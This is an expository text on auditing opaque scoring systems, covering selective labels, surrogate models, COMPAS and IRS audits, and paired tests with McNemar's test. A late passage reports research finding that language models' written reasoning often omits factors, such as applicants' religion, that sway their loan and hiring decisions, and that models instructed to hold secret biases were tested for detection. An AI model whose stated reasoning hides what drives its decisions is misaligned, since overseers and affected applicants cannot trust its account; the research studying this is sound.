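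An auditor cannot tell from the ordinary records which multiplier is right, but she can report the breakdown value, the smallest multiplier at which her finding might no longer hold. Rambachan and colleagues calculated one for 372,346 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia between 2017 and 2019. Only about a third of the applications led to a loan. In the other cases, either the bank refused or the applicant turned down its offer. The researchers trained a credit score on the funded loans and compared its errors for people with above- and below-median incomes.

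Assuming no unrecorded differences, the score's mean squared error (the average squared difference between the predicted risk and what happened) was 24% larger for people with lower incomes. The breakdown value was 1.69, so denying the disparity requires arguing that unfunded applicants could be at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones. That claim is not far-fetched, since the figure for the hypothetical lender is about 1.85 (120 defaults divided by the 65 predicted). The disparity also depended on the choice of measure. The score ranked borrowers by risk practically equally well across income groups, even before allowing for unrecorded differences.

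A related outcome known for everyone can also narrow the bounds. A lender might know whether refused applicants later defaulted on a credit card from another company. Suppose that the card and the loan have the same result for 92% of accepted applicants, and that 25% of refused applicants default on their cards. If the 92% match rate also holds for refused applicants, between 17% and 33% of them would have defaulted on the loan (25% plus or minus the 8% whose results differ). The assumption fails if being refused changes how people use their cards. Someone who cannot get a loan may run up card debt instead, and default on the card when she would have repaid the loan.

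### Finding a better system without knowing every outcome

A job-related selection procedure that disadvantages a group can still be unlawful under US employment law if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests. To show that such an alternative exists, an auditor has to compare the accuracy of two systems, and both may accept people whose outcomes were never observed.

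In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) show that an auditor can sometimes establish that an algorithm could be improved without assuming anything about the missing outcomes. They measure an algorithm's error rate in each of two groups and the gap between the groups' selection rates. An algorithm is on the fairness-accuracy frontier if no other algorithm does at least as well on all three measures and better on at least one. They test whether any values for the missing outcomes would put the current algorithm on the frontier. If none would, they can construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

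For example, suppose loan officers made the past decisions, and the lender now wants an algorithm that accepts first-time borrowers and refuses returning customers. In each group, the officers accepted 90 of 100 first-time borrowers, of whom 80 defaulted, so between 80 and 90 of the 100 would default if all were accepted. They accepted 80 of 100 returning customers, of whom 5 defaulted, so between 5 and 25 would default if all were accepted. An algorithm that accepted returning customers and refused first-time borrowers would have the same selection rates and make far fewer mistakes in both groups, even in the worst case.

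Real records will rarely be so clear. When the test is inconclusive and the data include accepted people of every kind, the auditor can estimate the frontier by assuming selection on observables. Liu, Molinari and Velez were still preparing applications to real data in October 2026, so we do not yet know how often the assumption-free test gives a definite answer.

### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

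None of these methods helps if the recorded outcome is a poor substitute for the one that matters. If the lender records only late payments and the auditor cares about full repayment, a lottery will show whether some refused applicants pay late, but not whether they repay in full.

Biased policing makes arrest records an unreliable measure of offending. A model that uses people's addresses may therefore predict arrests more accurately while misjudging who offends. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* challenges the common view that developers should give a model all the data they have.

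The best-known example is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), in which Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that helped US hospitals choose patients for extra care. The algorithm scored patients by predicting how much their healthcare would cost. The researchers obtained scores, costs and medical records for about 6,000 Black and 43,500 White patients at one academic hospital.

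The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an audit of its cost predictions would have found little wrong. The medical records showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. In the simulation, the Black share of automatically enrolled patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

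### Simulating other rules with random tax audits

Elzayn and colleagues, who cite the healthcare study as a precedent, wanted to know why the IRS audited Black claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit at roughly three times the rate of other claimants. Their study faced both problems, because the IRS learns how much tax someone underpaid only if it audits them, and it may also have been looking for the wrong kind of underpayment.

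Random audits provided the missing outcomes. Each year the IRS selects between 13,500 and 15,500 returns by stratified random sampling and examines them almost line by line for research. Elzayn and colleagues pooled 71,878 of these audits from 2010 to 2014 and weighted them to represent all taxpayers. They found that Black claimants tended to underpay by larger amounts, but that the IRS audited them more often than other claimants at every level of underpayment.

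The researchers then treated the randomly audited claimants as a small population in which they knew everyone's true underpayment. They ranked these people by various rules, selected the top 1.45% to match the IRS's actual audit rate for claimants, and used imputed race to calculate how often each rule would select Black and other claimants:

| Rule for choosing whom to audit | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
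|---|---|---|
| IRS practice, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest actual underpayment of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Largest predicted underpayment of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual overclaim of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted overclaim of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |

The IRS could not use the two rules based on actual amounts, because it cannot know these amounts before an audit. But the rules help separate the effect of the target from the effect of prediction errors. Even with perfect predictions, Black claimants would face fewer audits than others when the target is total underpayment, and more when it is overclaimed credits.

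Black claimants and other claimants tend to make different kinds of mistakes. An estimated 26.6% of Black claimants wrongly claimed a child or other dependant, compared with 16.3% of others, and such errors lead to large overclaims of credits. The largest underpayments came mostly from people who hid business income and so appeared poor enough to qualify for the credit, and these people were disproportionately not Black. A rule based only on credits ranks them too low, because a credit has a maximum value and hidden income does not.

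Prediction errors added to the disparity. The gap in audit rates was 1.08 percentage points when the researchers ranked people by actual overclaims, and 1.75 when they used predictions, which is close to the IRS's own gap of 1.96. One possible source of error is that the IRS checks parents' claims against birth certificates, which more often lacked the father's details for children claimed by Black taxpayers.

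The IRS keeps its selection method confidential, so the conclusion that its choice of target caused much of the disparity is partly an inference, but the evidence for it is good. Government documents describe the main audit programme for these claimants as a search for people ineligible for credits, and the simulated rule designed to find such people produced nearly the same disparity as the real rule. The IRS's actual audits also followed predicted overclaims much more closely than predicted total underpayment. Even thorough random audits miss some hidden income, but earlier research found that this happens mainly among the highest earners, few of whom claim this credit.

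Changing the target would make the audits more expensive, because audits of claimants with substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93% of the total, and each costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that the additional underpayment detected would considerably exceed the additional cost, although the IRS might have to do fewer audits at first. Congress sets the rules for the credit but does not require the IRS to pursue overclaimed credits ahead of other underpayments, so the agency could change the target itself.

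## Building a stand-in for the opaque model

Elzayn and colleagues simulated rules that the IRS might be using. Auditors can go further by training a surrogate model on the system's own scores or decisions. If the surrogate is simple enough to read, auditors can use it to estimate which inputs raise or lower a person's score, and by how much.

### From collected scores to suspected faults

Suppose an auditor wants to know how a lender's model scores applicants. She starts by collecting sets of inputs and the score the model gave each one. She can get these from decision records, but the records cover only people who applied. Querying the model is better if she can do it, because she can include combinations of inputs that are rare among applicants.

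Next she chooses a type of model that people can read. A linear model adds or subtracts a fixed number of points for each input. A short decision tree uses a few yes-or-no questions. An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results, so the points for age, for example, can rise and then fall. She fits the surrogate to most of her examples by minimizing the average squared difference between its predictions and the lender's scores.

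She measures fidelity on the examples she held back. A common measure is R-squared:

*R*² = 1 − Σ(score − surrogate's prediction)² / Σ(score − average score)²

A surrogate that predicts the average score for everyone has an *R*² of 0, and a perfect copy has an *R*² of 1. If the lender's scores typically differ from their average by 50 points and the surrogate's predictions typically differ from the scores by 10, *R*² is 1 − 10²/50² = 0.96. For yes-or-no decisions, she can use the percentage of people on whom the surrogate and the system agree. Either way, she should also calculate fidelity separately for each group that concerns her. A surrogate with high fidelity copies the system's mistakes too, so its predictions can still be wrong.

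Finally, the auditor examines the surrogate for signs of possible faults in the lender's model. If the surrogate subtracts 40 points for postcodes in the north of a city, she cannot yet accuse the lender of anything, because she has only found the deduction in her own model. She has to send the lender's model pairs of applications that differ only in postcode and see whether the scores differ by about 40 points.

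### Comparing the scores with what happened

Developers trained small, fast models to imitate large ones, a technique they called distillation, before auditors adopted it. In *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016) mention readable "shadow models" that a system's creators could build. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) turned the idea into an audit method for outsiders who have records of scores and outcomes but cannot query the model.

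The auditor trains two additive models on the same people and the same inputs. The mimic model predicts the system's score, and the outcome model predicts what happened to each person, such as whether a borrower defaulted. Because both models are sums of separate curves, she can subtract one from the other, input by input:

difference for an input = its contribution to the mimic model − its contribution to the outcome model

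Both contributions are measured in log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the outcome. If being a tenant adds 0.5 to the mimic model's log-odds of default but 0.2 to the outcome model's, the system may be overstating tenants' risk. Subtracting one from the other makes sense only if the system's scores rise linearly with the log-odds of the outcome, so Tan and colleagues rescale scores that do not. They also calculate a confidence interval for each difference, to avoid mistaking chance variation for a fault in the system.

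Researchers tested the mimic model on two systems whose workings they partly knew. One was a published formula for the risk that someone stopped by the New York police had a weapon. It gave 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in clothing. From 126,457 scored stops with 40 recorded inputs, the mimic model recovered these point values and gave every other input zero. The other was a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The police had released 16 inputs and named the eight that the score used. The mimic model gave weight to those eight and none to the rest, which included race and sex.

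With this method, the auditor does not need to know in advance what to look for. In records from the online lender Lending Club, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the time of the US housing crisis, than in later years. The company's scores reflected this only weakly, perhaps because it was slow to update its model. But the data covered only loans that Lending Club financed, so the outcome model could not show whether the scores were wrong about the people it refused. The auditor will also miss a bias that the scores and the recorded outcomes share. If police arrest members of one group more readily, and a risk score has the same bias, the stand-in and the outcome model will agree.

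### Missing inputs and the dispute over COMPAS

Tan and colleagues also audited COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. They used records from Broward County, Florida, that the news organisation ProPublica had collected. The number of previous offences had a very similar effect on predicted risk in the mimic and outcome models. But the mimic model assigned higher risk to Black defendants, and lower risk to White defendants, than the outcomes warranted.

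Such a difference can appear even if the system does not use race. Suppose a score adds 2 points for being out of work and nothing for race, and that 60% of one group and 20% of another are out of work. If the auditor's records omit employment, her surrogate will add 0.8 points for belonging to the first group (2 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.2), because group membership is its closest available proxy for employment.

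Tan and colleagues propose a test for this problem. If the records lack an input that affects the score and also predicts the outcome, the mimic and outcome models tend to make large errors about the same people. The auditor calculates the correlation between the two models' errors. It was close to zero for the other three systems, but for COMPAS the 95% confidence interval was 0.10 to 0.13. Every type of surrogate they tried had a typical error of about 2 points or more on COMPAS's ten-point scale. Adding 3,000 people to the training data reduced this error only from 2.0 to 1.98, so missing inputs are a more likely explanation than too few records.

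Passing this test does not prove that the records are complete, because the test cannot detect an input that affects the score but is unrelated to the outcome. An auditor would want to find that kind of input.

The best-known analysis of COMPAS, published by ProPublica in 2016, reported that COMPAS was 45% more likely to predict a future crime for Black defendants, after accounting for age, gender, criminal history and later reoffending. The regression behind this figure is a kind of surrogate, since it predicts COMPAS scores from the available inputs. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) argues that this analysis and Distill-and-Compare's were both invalid because so many inputs were missing. Even after adding probation records, Rudin, Wang and Coker had none of the 12 questionnaire items on work and education or the 10 on drug use.

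Rudin and colleagues tried to get around the gap by isolating the effect of age. According to the COMPAS guide, only a person's age and age at first arrest can lower the score. People with no criminal history whose first arrest was at their current age should therefore have the lowest scores for that age, and the guide's formula implies that these scores fall in a straight line as age rises. Instead, the decline slowed with age. Before conversion to the ten-point scale, the general score fell by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, 0.032 a year from then to age 50 and 0.021 a year after that. The researchers concluded that ProPublica had assumed the wrong relationship between age and the score, which matters because Black defendants in the data were younger on average.

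Rudin, Wang and Coker then subtracted the age effect and trained models to predict what was left, with and without race. In their 2018 preprint of the paper, adding race to the best model reduced its typical error only from 0.520 to 0.506. They took this as a sign that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are accounted for.

That conclusion is stronger than the figures allow. If race were unrelated to the other inputs, an unexplained gap of 0.24 points between two groups of equal size would produce the same small improvement (√[(0.520² − 0.506²) / 0.25] = 0.24). For a defendant under 33, a gap of that size is about the same as the effect of a four-year difference in age. The missing answers about work and drugs could also affect this analysis, and Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS can verify their hypotheses.

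The company's reply showed how little outsiders had known about COMPAS. Rudin and her co-authors quote it in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020). Northpointe, which owns COMPAS and now trades as equivant, called the formula in its guide an informal description, which Rudin and her co-authors took as a sign that COMPAS does transform age. Northpointe also told them that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas they had counted charges. When they switched to arrests, the effect of criminal history became somewhat clearer. They had also described COMPAS as using up to 137 variables, but equivant explains in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of these concern a defendant's needs and do not affect the risk score. The violence score uses at most 26 variables.

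ProPublica also compared error rates between Black and White defendants. That comparison does not need a surrogate, so missing inputs do not affect it. Rudin and colleagues, like Northpointe, dispute its conclusions on other grounds.

### What high fidelity can hide

Even when the auditor has every input, a surrogate can agree with the opaque model on most cases and still be wrong about an entire group. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications, 200 of them from people who recently arrived in the country, and refuses all 200. The auditor's surrogate approves those 200 and agrees with the lender about everyone else, so overall agreement is 9,800 / 10,000, or 98%. If the auditor checked fidelity on 100 applicants drawn at random, there would be a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) that the sample included no recent arrivals.

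The lowest agreement possible within a subgroup is

1 − (1 − overall agreement) / (subgroup's share of the population)

or zero if this is negative. With 98% overall agreement, the minimum is 90% for a group that makes up a fifth of applicants, and zero for one that makes up 2%. To guarantee 90% agreement within the smaller group, overall agreement would have to be 99.8%. It is easier to measure fidelity in the subgroup directly, but this takes a reasonable number of cases. If the auditor checks 30 recent arrivals and finds no disagreement, the true rate of disagreement could still be nearly 10%.

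Two surrogates can also have the same fidelity but imply different reasons. Suppose that everyone in the records with a northern postcode has an irregular income, and that nobody else does. A surrogate that subtracts 40 points for the postcode makes the same predictions for these records as one that subtracts 40 for irregular income, but the first suggests discrimination by area and the second an ordinary credit judgement. An auditor who can query the system can test the two explanations by inventing an applicant with a northern postcode and a steady salary. Without queries, she should report the range of explanations that fit about equally well. Rudin and colleagues cite work by Fisher and others that does this for COMPAS by finding, among the models that approximate it well, those that depend most and least on race.

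A surrogate may also be too simple to show the fault. In a simulation from *Model-Agnostic Auditing* (Hansen and Loftus, 2023), the chance of a job interview rises with age for one gender and falls with age for the other. If the two effects are equally strong and the groups equally large, a surrogate with one curve for age will show no effect of age. To see the problem, the auditor has to let the effect of age vary by gender.

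The same simulation illustrates how gaps in the data carry over to a surrogate. Only 23% of one gender applied for the job, compared with 63% of the other, so a model trained on applicants does not represent everyone who was looking for work. An auditor with query access can fill many of the gaps and check each suspected fault on the system itself, though she still needs outside data to learn who was discouraged from applying. For surrogates, then, Hansen and Loftus go too far in questioning whether any explanation based only on inputs and outputs can support a black-box audit.

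### A blinded test with planted flaws

Auditors of real systems rarely learn whether they found every flaw. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, avoided this problem by planting the flaws themselves. They took the records of a trial of 19,435 stroke patients in 36 countries and reserved those of the last 7,686 patients to join as test data. They trained four types of model on the remaining records, with one of each type predicting death within six months and another predicting death or dependency at six months. They kept these eight clean models and made three copies of each with one planted flaw per copy, for a total of 32 models, 24 of them flawed.

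The flaws were of three kinds. Some copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup, such as women with a particular loss of vision, by 1 unit of log-odds, enough to lower a predicted risk from 50% to 27%. Others reversed the effect of an established risk factor, so that being drowsy after a stroke, for example, lowered the predicted risk. In the rest, the predicted log-odds jumped or dropped by 1 unit at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

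OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times, in 96 separate runs. It could run calculations and obtain the model's predictions for any patients it invented, but could not see the model itself. The instructions listed the three kinds of problem but did not mention that anyone had planted them. Each run produced a surrogate, a list of suspected problems and a list of unexpected relationships, in a format that a program could check against rules fixed beforehand. A typical run took 16 minutes.

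The surrogates had a mean *R*² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for a conventional surrogate built by an analyst. They were also much longer, with a median of 128 terms against the analyst's 42, so few clinicians could understand one at a glance. The analyst's version again shows that a surrogate can have high overall fidelity and still miss a model's flaws. Its *R*² was at least 0.904 for every model, but it could not have revealed the flaws in the eight planted subgroups because it had no term for the combinations of conditions that defined them.

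GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The three runs on each model agreed, so this is equivalent to 23 successes in 24 models, with a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%. The flaw it missed was the smallest of the reversed risk factors. In 68 of the 69 successful runs, the planted flaw was the first problem on the list.

The lists also contained a great deal else. Of 1,089 reported problems that the program could check, 655 (60%) failed. Liu and Yang had expected no more than 10% to fail. A report of a jump or a misjudged subgroup passed only if the effect was at least 0.25 units of log-odds, averaged over patients. After seeing the results, they sorted the failures into three types:

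| Result of the check | Reports |
|---|---|
| Passed | 434 (40%) |
| Failed: present on average, but below 0.25 | 412 (38%) |
| Failed: true for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 (7%) |
| Failed: not found in the model | 164 (15%) |

Most of the failures were therefore real but small. All but 3 of the 412 failures were steps in the two types of model built from many small rules, such as "add 0.1 if the patient is over 72". Predictions from these models move in small jumps even when nothing is wrong. GPT-6 Astra was told to list abrupt steps with no clinical basis and was given no minimum size, so it included these. The median step was 0.15, which moves a predicted risk of 50% to about 54%. An eighth were below 0.05, too small for most clinicians to care about.

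Reading only the top of each list would not solve the problem, because an auditor of a real system does not know whether it has a serious flaw. On the clean models, 21 of 24 runs reported at least one problem. The first problem listed passed the check in only 6 of those runs, and in 11 it was not in the model at all. Liu and Yang suggest having the language model propose problems and a program check each one with queries before a person reads the list.

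A program the researchers wrote found all 24 flaws, and all 45 of its reports passed the check. But they wrote it knowing the three kinds of flaw, gave it a list of established risk factors and had it use the same measures as the check. GPT-6 Astra had no such list or search procedure, though it also had information about which kinds of problem to look for. The test does not show how either would perform on an unexpected kind of flaw, and most of the planted flaws were large.

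Liu and Yang also gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of the two clean neural networks. Its surrogates then had a mean *R*² of 0.951, compared with 0.947 using queries alone. This is some evidence that query access is enough, but it comes from only two small networks with 25 inputs and no planted flaws.

Even a faithful surrogate describes the model, not the patients, so a surprising pattern in it is not necessarily a medical discovery. GPT-6 Astra found 601 unexpected relationships in the clean models, but only 11% held among patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of random pairs of inputs.

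### Using a range of surrogates to measure disparity

A surrogate that predicts individual scores well may still misjudge the difference between groups. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, examined this with a hate-speech classifier they had deliberately biased. They sought to estimate the gap between groups in AUC, the probability that a system scores a randomly chosen hateful comment above a randomly chosen harmless one. A surrogate trained on the classifier's answers often got the direction of the gap right early, but needed roughly 500 to 750 queries to reproduce its size reliably.

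Their method, called BAFA, works with many surrogates rather than treating any single one as a copy of the system. After each batch of queries, it considers all the surrogates of a chosen type whose scores are within 0.01 of every answer so far. It searches among them for the two with the largest and smallest gaps between groups, and these gaps are the ends of the interval. If they were 0.20 and 0.05, the estimate would be the midpoint, 0.125, give or take 0.075. BAFA next queries the comments on which these two surrogates disagree most, because the answers should rule out at least one of them and narrow the interval.

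BAFA needed an average of 144 queries to bring the error below 0.02 for the hate-speech classifier, compared with 5,956 for ordinary sampling balanced by group. In a second audit, of how well OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini inferred people's occupations from short biographies, the figures were 340 and 1,748. However, each BAFA audit takes several hours of computing.

The interval's reliability still depends on the type of surrogate. Hartmann and colleagues used versions of BERT, a small language model. For the hate-speech classifier, which is related to BERT, the interval contained the true gap at least 95% of the time. For GPT-4.1-mini, which is much larger and built differently, the interval contained the true gap only 33% to 37% of the time. It missed by an average of only about 0.01, but the true gap was just 0.02 to 0.045. The researchers advise against treating the interval as a guarantee when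 the surrogate and the audited system differ in this way.

BAFA also requires the true outcome and group membership for every item in the test set. A researcher can label comments as hateful or harmless, but an auditor of a lender would first have to obtain or impute the outcomes of refused applicants, and any errors in those outcomes would carry over into the interval.

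## Paired tests on a model the auditor can query

To check what a surrogate suggests, an auditor can run paired tests on the lender's own model, for example with two applications that differ only in postcode. If the two receive different decisions, they form a discordant pair. The auditor doesn't need to know who would have repaid, because the test measures only the effect of the change. She should still run many pairs, since any one discordant pair may be an accident.

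### Sending the same application twice

Some systems give different answers to the same input, so the auditor should measure this noise before she changes anything. *Humanless Resources?*, published by the London campaign group Privacy International in July 2026, shows how large the noise can be. The group opened free trial accounts as an employer on two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. It posted ten identical adverts for a legal officer and ten for a technologist, and one member of staff per role sent the same CV to all ten (Privacy International, *Technical Annex*, 2026).

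Talenteria scored the legal officer's CV from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10, and the technologist's from 1.9 to 3.3. Manatal was more consistent with the technologist's own CV, giving eight of the ten copies a 28% match, but it gave a ChatGPT-written CV for the same role both 55% and 78%. In Talenteria's video interviews, conducted by an AI interviewer, the legal officer's scripted answers scored between 4.9 and 6.0.

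Employers on Talenteria could set the software to reject everyone below a chosen score. Two of the ten legal officer scores were below 6, the threshold the group later set. If the CV really has a 20% chance of scoring below 6, two copies of it will fall on opposite sides of the threshold 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). An auditor who had put a man's name on one copy and a woman's on the other could easily have mistaken such a split for discrimination. Ten scores give only a rough estimate of the noise, but they show that a handful of pairs would be worthless here.

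Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Auditors often set it to zero, but Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) caution in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that this does not guarantee identical answers. Someone testing a finished product usually can't change the setting anyway.

The auditor also has to measure noise using the same number of submissions as the comparison. Suppose an auditor sends one CV under four names and takes the gap between the highest and lowest scores. With typical random variation, that gap will on average be about 1.8 times the gap between two identical submissions, even if the names have no effect, because the range of four scores tends to be wider than the range of two. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of tests for language models that make decisions, warns that auditors who don't correct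 for this difference will mistake noise for bias.

### Changing one thing and checking that nothing else changed

The auditor next needs realistic applications, ideally from real records with the names removed. She copies each one, changes the chosen feature in the copy, and has a program list any other differences between the two versions.

Checking that two versions differ only where intended doesn't isolate the effect of one trait if the intended edit changes two things at once. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Their program rejected any difference outside the passages they meant to alter. But besides names, titles and pronouns, those passages included descriptive words chosen to reflect how people often describe women and men,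 such as "empathetic" in female versions and "decisive" in male ones.

All five language models in the study estimated higher average salaries for the male versions, by 1.0% to 2.8%. To separate the two causes, the researchers took 300 résumés and also made versions with a man's name and the female wording, and the reverse. They ran these through four of the models, here in the role of an ordinary recruiter:

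| Model | Effect of male name, title and pronouns | Effect of male wording | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

For GPT-4o-mini, the wording accounts for the whole gap. The negative effect of the name is small enough to be due to chance. An auditor who saw only the last column would have reported that all four models value men more highly.

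The two groups can also end up with different applications when the auditor analyses only part of her data. Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions to test whether their results held, and the comparison between Black and White names appeared to reverse. But the Black names in this smaller sample had come with weaker applications, averaging 2.96 on a five-point scale against 3.39 for the others. When they compared the names on the same applications, the apparent effect shrank from −0.32 points to −0.01.

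### McNemar's test

Suppose an auditor sends a lender's model 2,000 pairs of applications, with a postcode from the south of the city in one version and from the north in the other. In 1,910 pairs, the model makes the same decision on both versions. In 58 it approves only the southern version, and in 32 only the northern one.

If the postcode made no difference, each of the 90 discordant pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's test asks how surprising the actual split would then be. Write *b* for the number of discordant pairs that go one way and *c* for the number that go the other:

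statistic = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (58 − 32)² / 90 = 7.5

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. For 7.5 the *p*-value is about 0.006, so a split this uneven would occur by chance about 6 times in 1,000. Some auditors subtract 1 from the difference between *b* and *c* before squaring it, which makes a significant result slightly less likely. Here that gives 6.9 and a *p*-value of about 0.008. With a couple of dozen discordant pairs or fewer, calculating the exact coin-toss probability is safer.

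The size of the effect depends on all *n* = 2,000 pairs:

effect = (*b* − *c*) / *n* = 26 / 2,000 = 1.3 percentage points

margin of error = 1.96 × √[*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*] / *n* = 0.9 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval is therefore about 0.4 to 2.2 points. Pairing makes this precision possible. If the auditor had instead sent 2,000 applications with southern postcodes and a different 2,000 with northern ones, and the lender approved about half of all applicants, a gap of 1.3 points could easily have arisen by chance (*z* = 0.8).

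The postcode didn't necessarily change all 90 decisions. If the auditor had sent 2,000 unaltered applications twice and 60 of the decisions had changed, most of the 90 could be noise. Noise tends to change decisions equally in both directions, so it doesn't explain the surplus of 26, but it does prevent her from attributing any one applicant's rejection to the postcode. She should also send the two versions in random order. If all the southern versions went first and the lender updated its model halfway through, the update would look like an effect of postcode.

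McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 job adverts. A model's unusual reaction to one advert may affect all four pairs, so the researchers also calculated confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling whole adverts, and their conclusions held.

### How many pairs to send

For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% level, the auditor needs roughly

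number of pairs = 7.84 × share of pairs that are discordant / effect²

| True effect | If 4.5% of pairs are discordant | If 20% are discordant |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percentage points | 390 | 1,700 |
| 1.3 percentage points | 2,100 | 9,300 |
| 1 percentage point | 3,500 | 16,000 |
| 0.5 percentage points | 14,000 | 63,000 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many pairs. Noise also raises the number needed, because it adds discordant pairs that carry no information about the effect. If the auditor tests many attributes and lowers her significance threshold from 5% to 0.1% to allow for this, she needs about 2.2 times as many pairs.

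A test that finds no disparity is informative only if it could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran checked whether theirs could by adding disparities of known size to their own data. When they shifted one group by 0.5 places in rankings of emergency patients, their analysis estimated a shift of 0.48. When they shifted it by 0.10, the estimate was 0.08, with an interval that included zero. Their method could therefore detect large disparities in those rankings, but not small ones reliably.

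### Searching for factors nobody thought to test

An auditor can test only the features that occur to her. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search. They also wanted to know whether language models admit to the factors that sway them, since many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their method works in five steps:

1. A program sorts the applications into ten clusters of similar texts and picks three from each. A language model reads these 30 and proposes features that might affect decisions, such as religion or tone of writing. It does not see any of the audited model's answers.
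2. For each feature, another language model writes two versions of an application, one that adds or strengthens the feature and one that removes it. A third model looks for unintended changes. It threw out 42% of the proposed features.
3. The audited model decides on the original applications. If its reasoning cites a feature as grounds for more than 30% of these decisions, the program drops that feature, because the model is already open about it.
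4. The program tests the remaining features on about 200 pairs, then doubles the number at each stage. It applies McNemar's test each time.
5. It reads the reasoning behind the discordant pairs and drops any feature cited in more than 30% of them. The features that remain and have a significant effect are "unverbalized biases".

Testing many features repeatedly creates many chances for a false alarm. The researchers used the Bonferroni correction, dividing the 5% significance level by the number of features tested, typically 30 to 190. This limits the chance of even one false alarm and is stricter than the Benjamini–Hochberg method used on the pymetrics data. They also required much stronger evidence at early stages. A feature with a final threshold of 0.001 would need a *p*-value of about 0.000003 to pass at the halfway point. The program stopped testing features that had almost no chance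 of reaching significance. These stopping rules reduced the number of queries by about a third.

Arcuschin and colleagues applied the method to seven models released in 2025 by Google, OpenAI, xAI, Alibaba and Anthropic. The models decided whom to interview for a software job, whose loan to approve and whom to admit to university. Every gender effect that survived favoured women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. The search also found effects that the researchers had not seen in earlier manual tests. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, for example, was 4 percentage points more likely to interview people who spoke Spanish, although the job did not require Spanish.

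In the loan task, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from the majority religion. The two versions of each application differed by one sentence. In one pair, the model rejected one version, calling the applicant's debts an insurmountable concern, but approved the other, writing that creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

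The effect is well supported, with a *p*-value below one in a million. The published confidence interval of 0.4 to 7.0 points seems too wide for that *p*-value, because the researchers calculated it with a method meant for two separate samples. The *p*-value implies a range of roughly 2 to 5 points.

The 12.4% is harder to interpret. The models ran at a temperature of 0.7 and answered each version once, so nobody measured how often their decisions would have changed on an identical application. Across the study, 5% to 20% of pairs were discordant, while the net effects were between 1.5 and 6 points. Many of the changed decisions may therefore have been random, with no religious preference behind them that the reasoning could have mentioned. The low figure does show that someone reading the reasoning would have been unlikely to notice the effect.

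The check for unintended changes also missed some. Both of Google's Gemma models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone. In one original application, the applicant wanted to "take a nice vacation, just relax and have some great times". In the formal version, the vacation became "much-needed", which adds a reason for the loan as well as changing the tone.

To test the method, the researchers instructed a model to favour or penalise 20 features, sometimes secretly and sometimes openly. The program found 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly set aside all 40 open ones. But an auditor looking for discrimination should include open biases, because a lender that openly penalises a religion is still discriminating. In university admissions, the program reported nothing against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, largely because that model mentions applicants' demographics so freely that the filter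 removed most of the features.

### Adding the employer's instructions

A model can pass a simple test and fail once it has the information a real employer would give it. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested models on screening IT résumés that differed only in cues to race and gender. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. With little other context, the gaps in interview rates between groups were close to zero.

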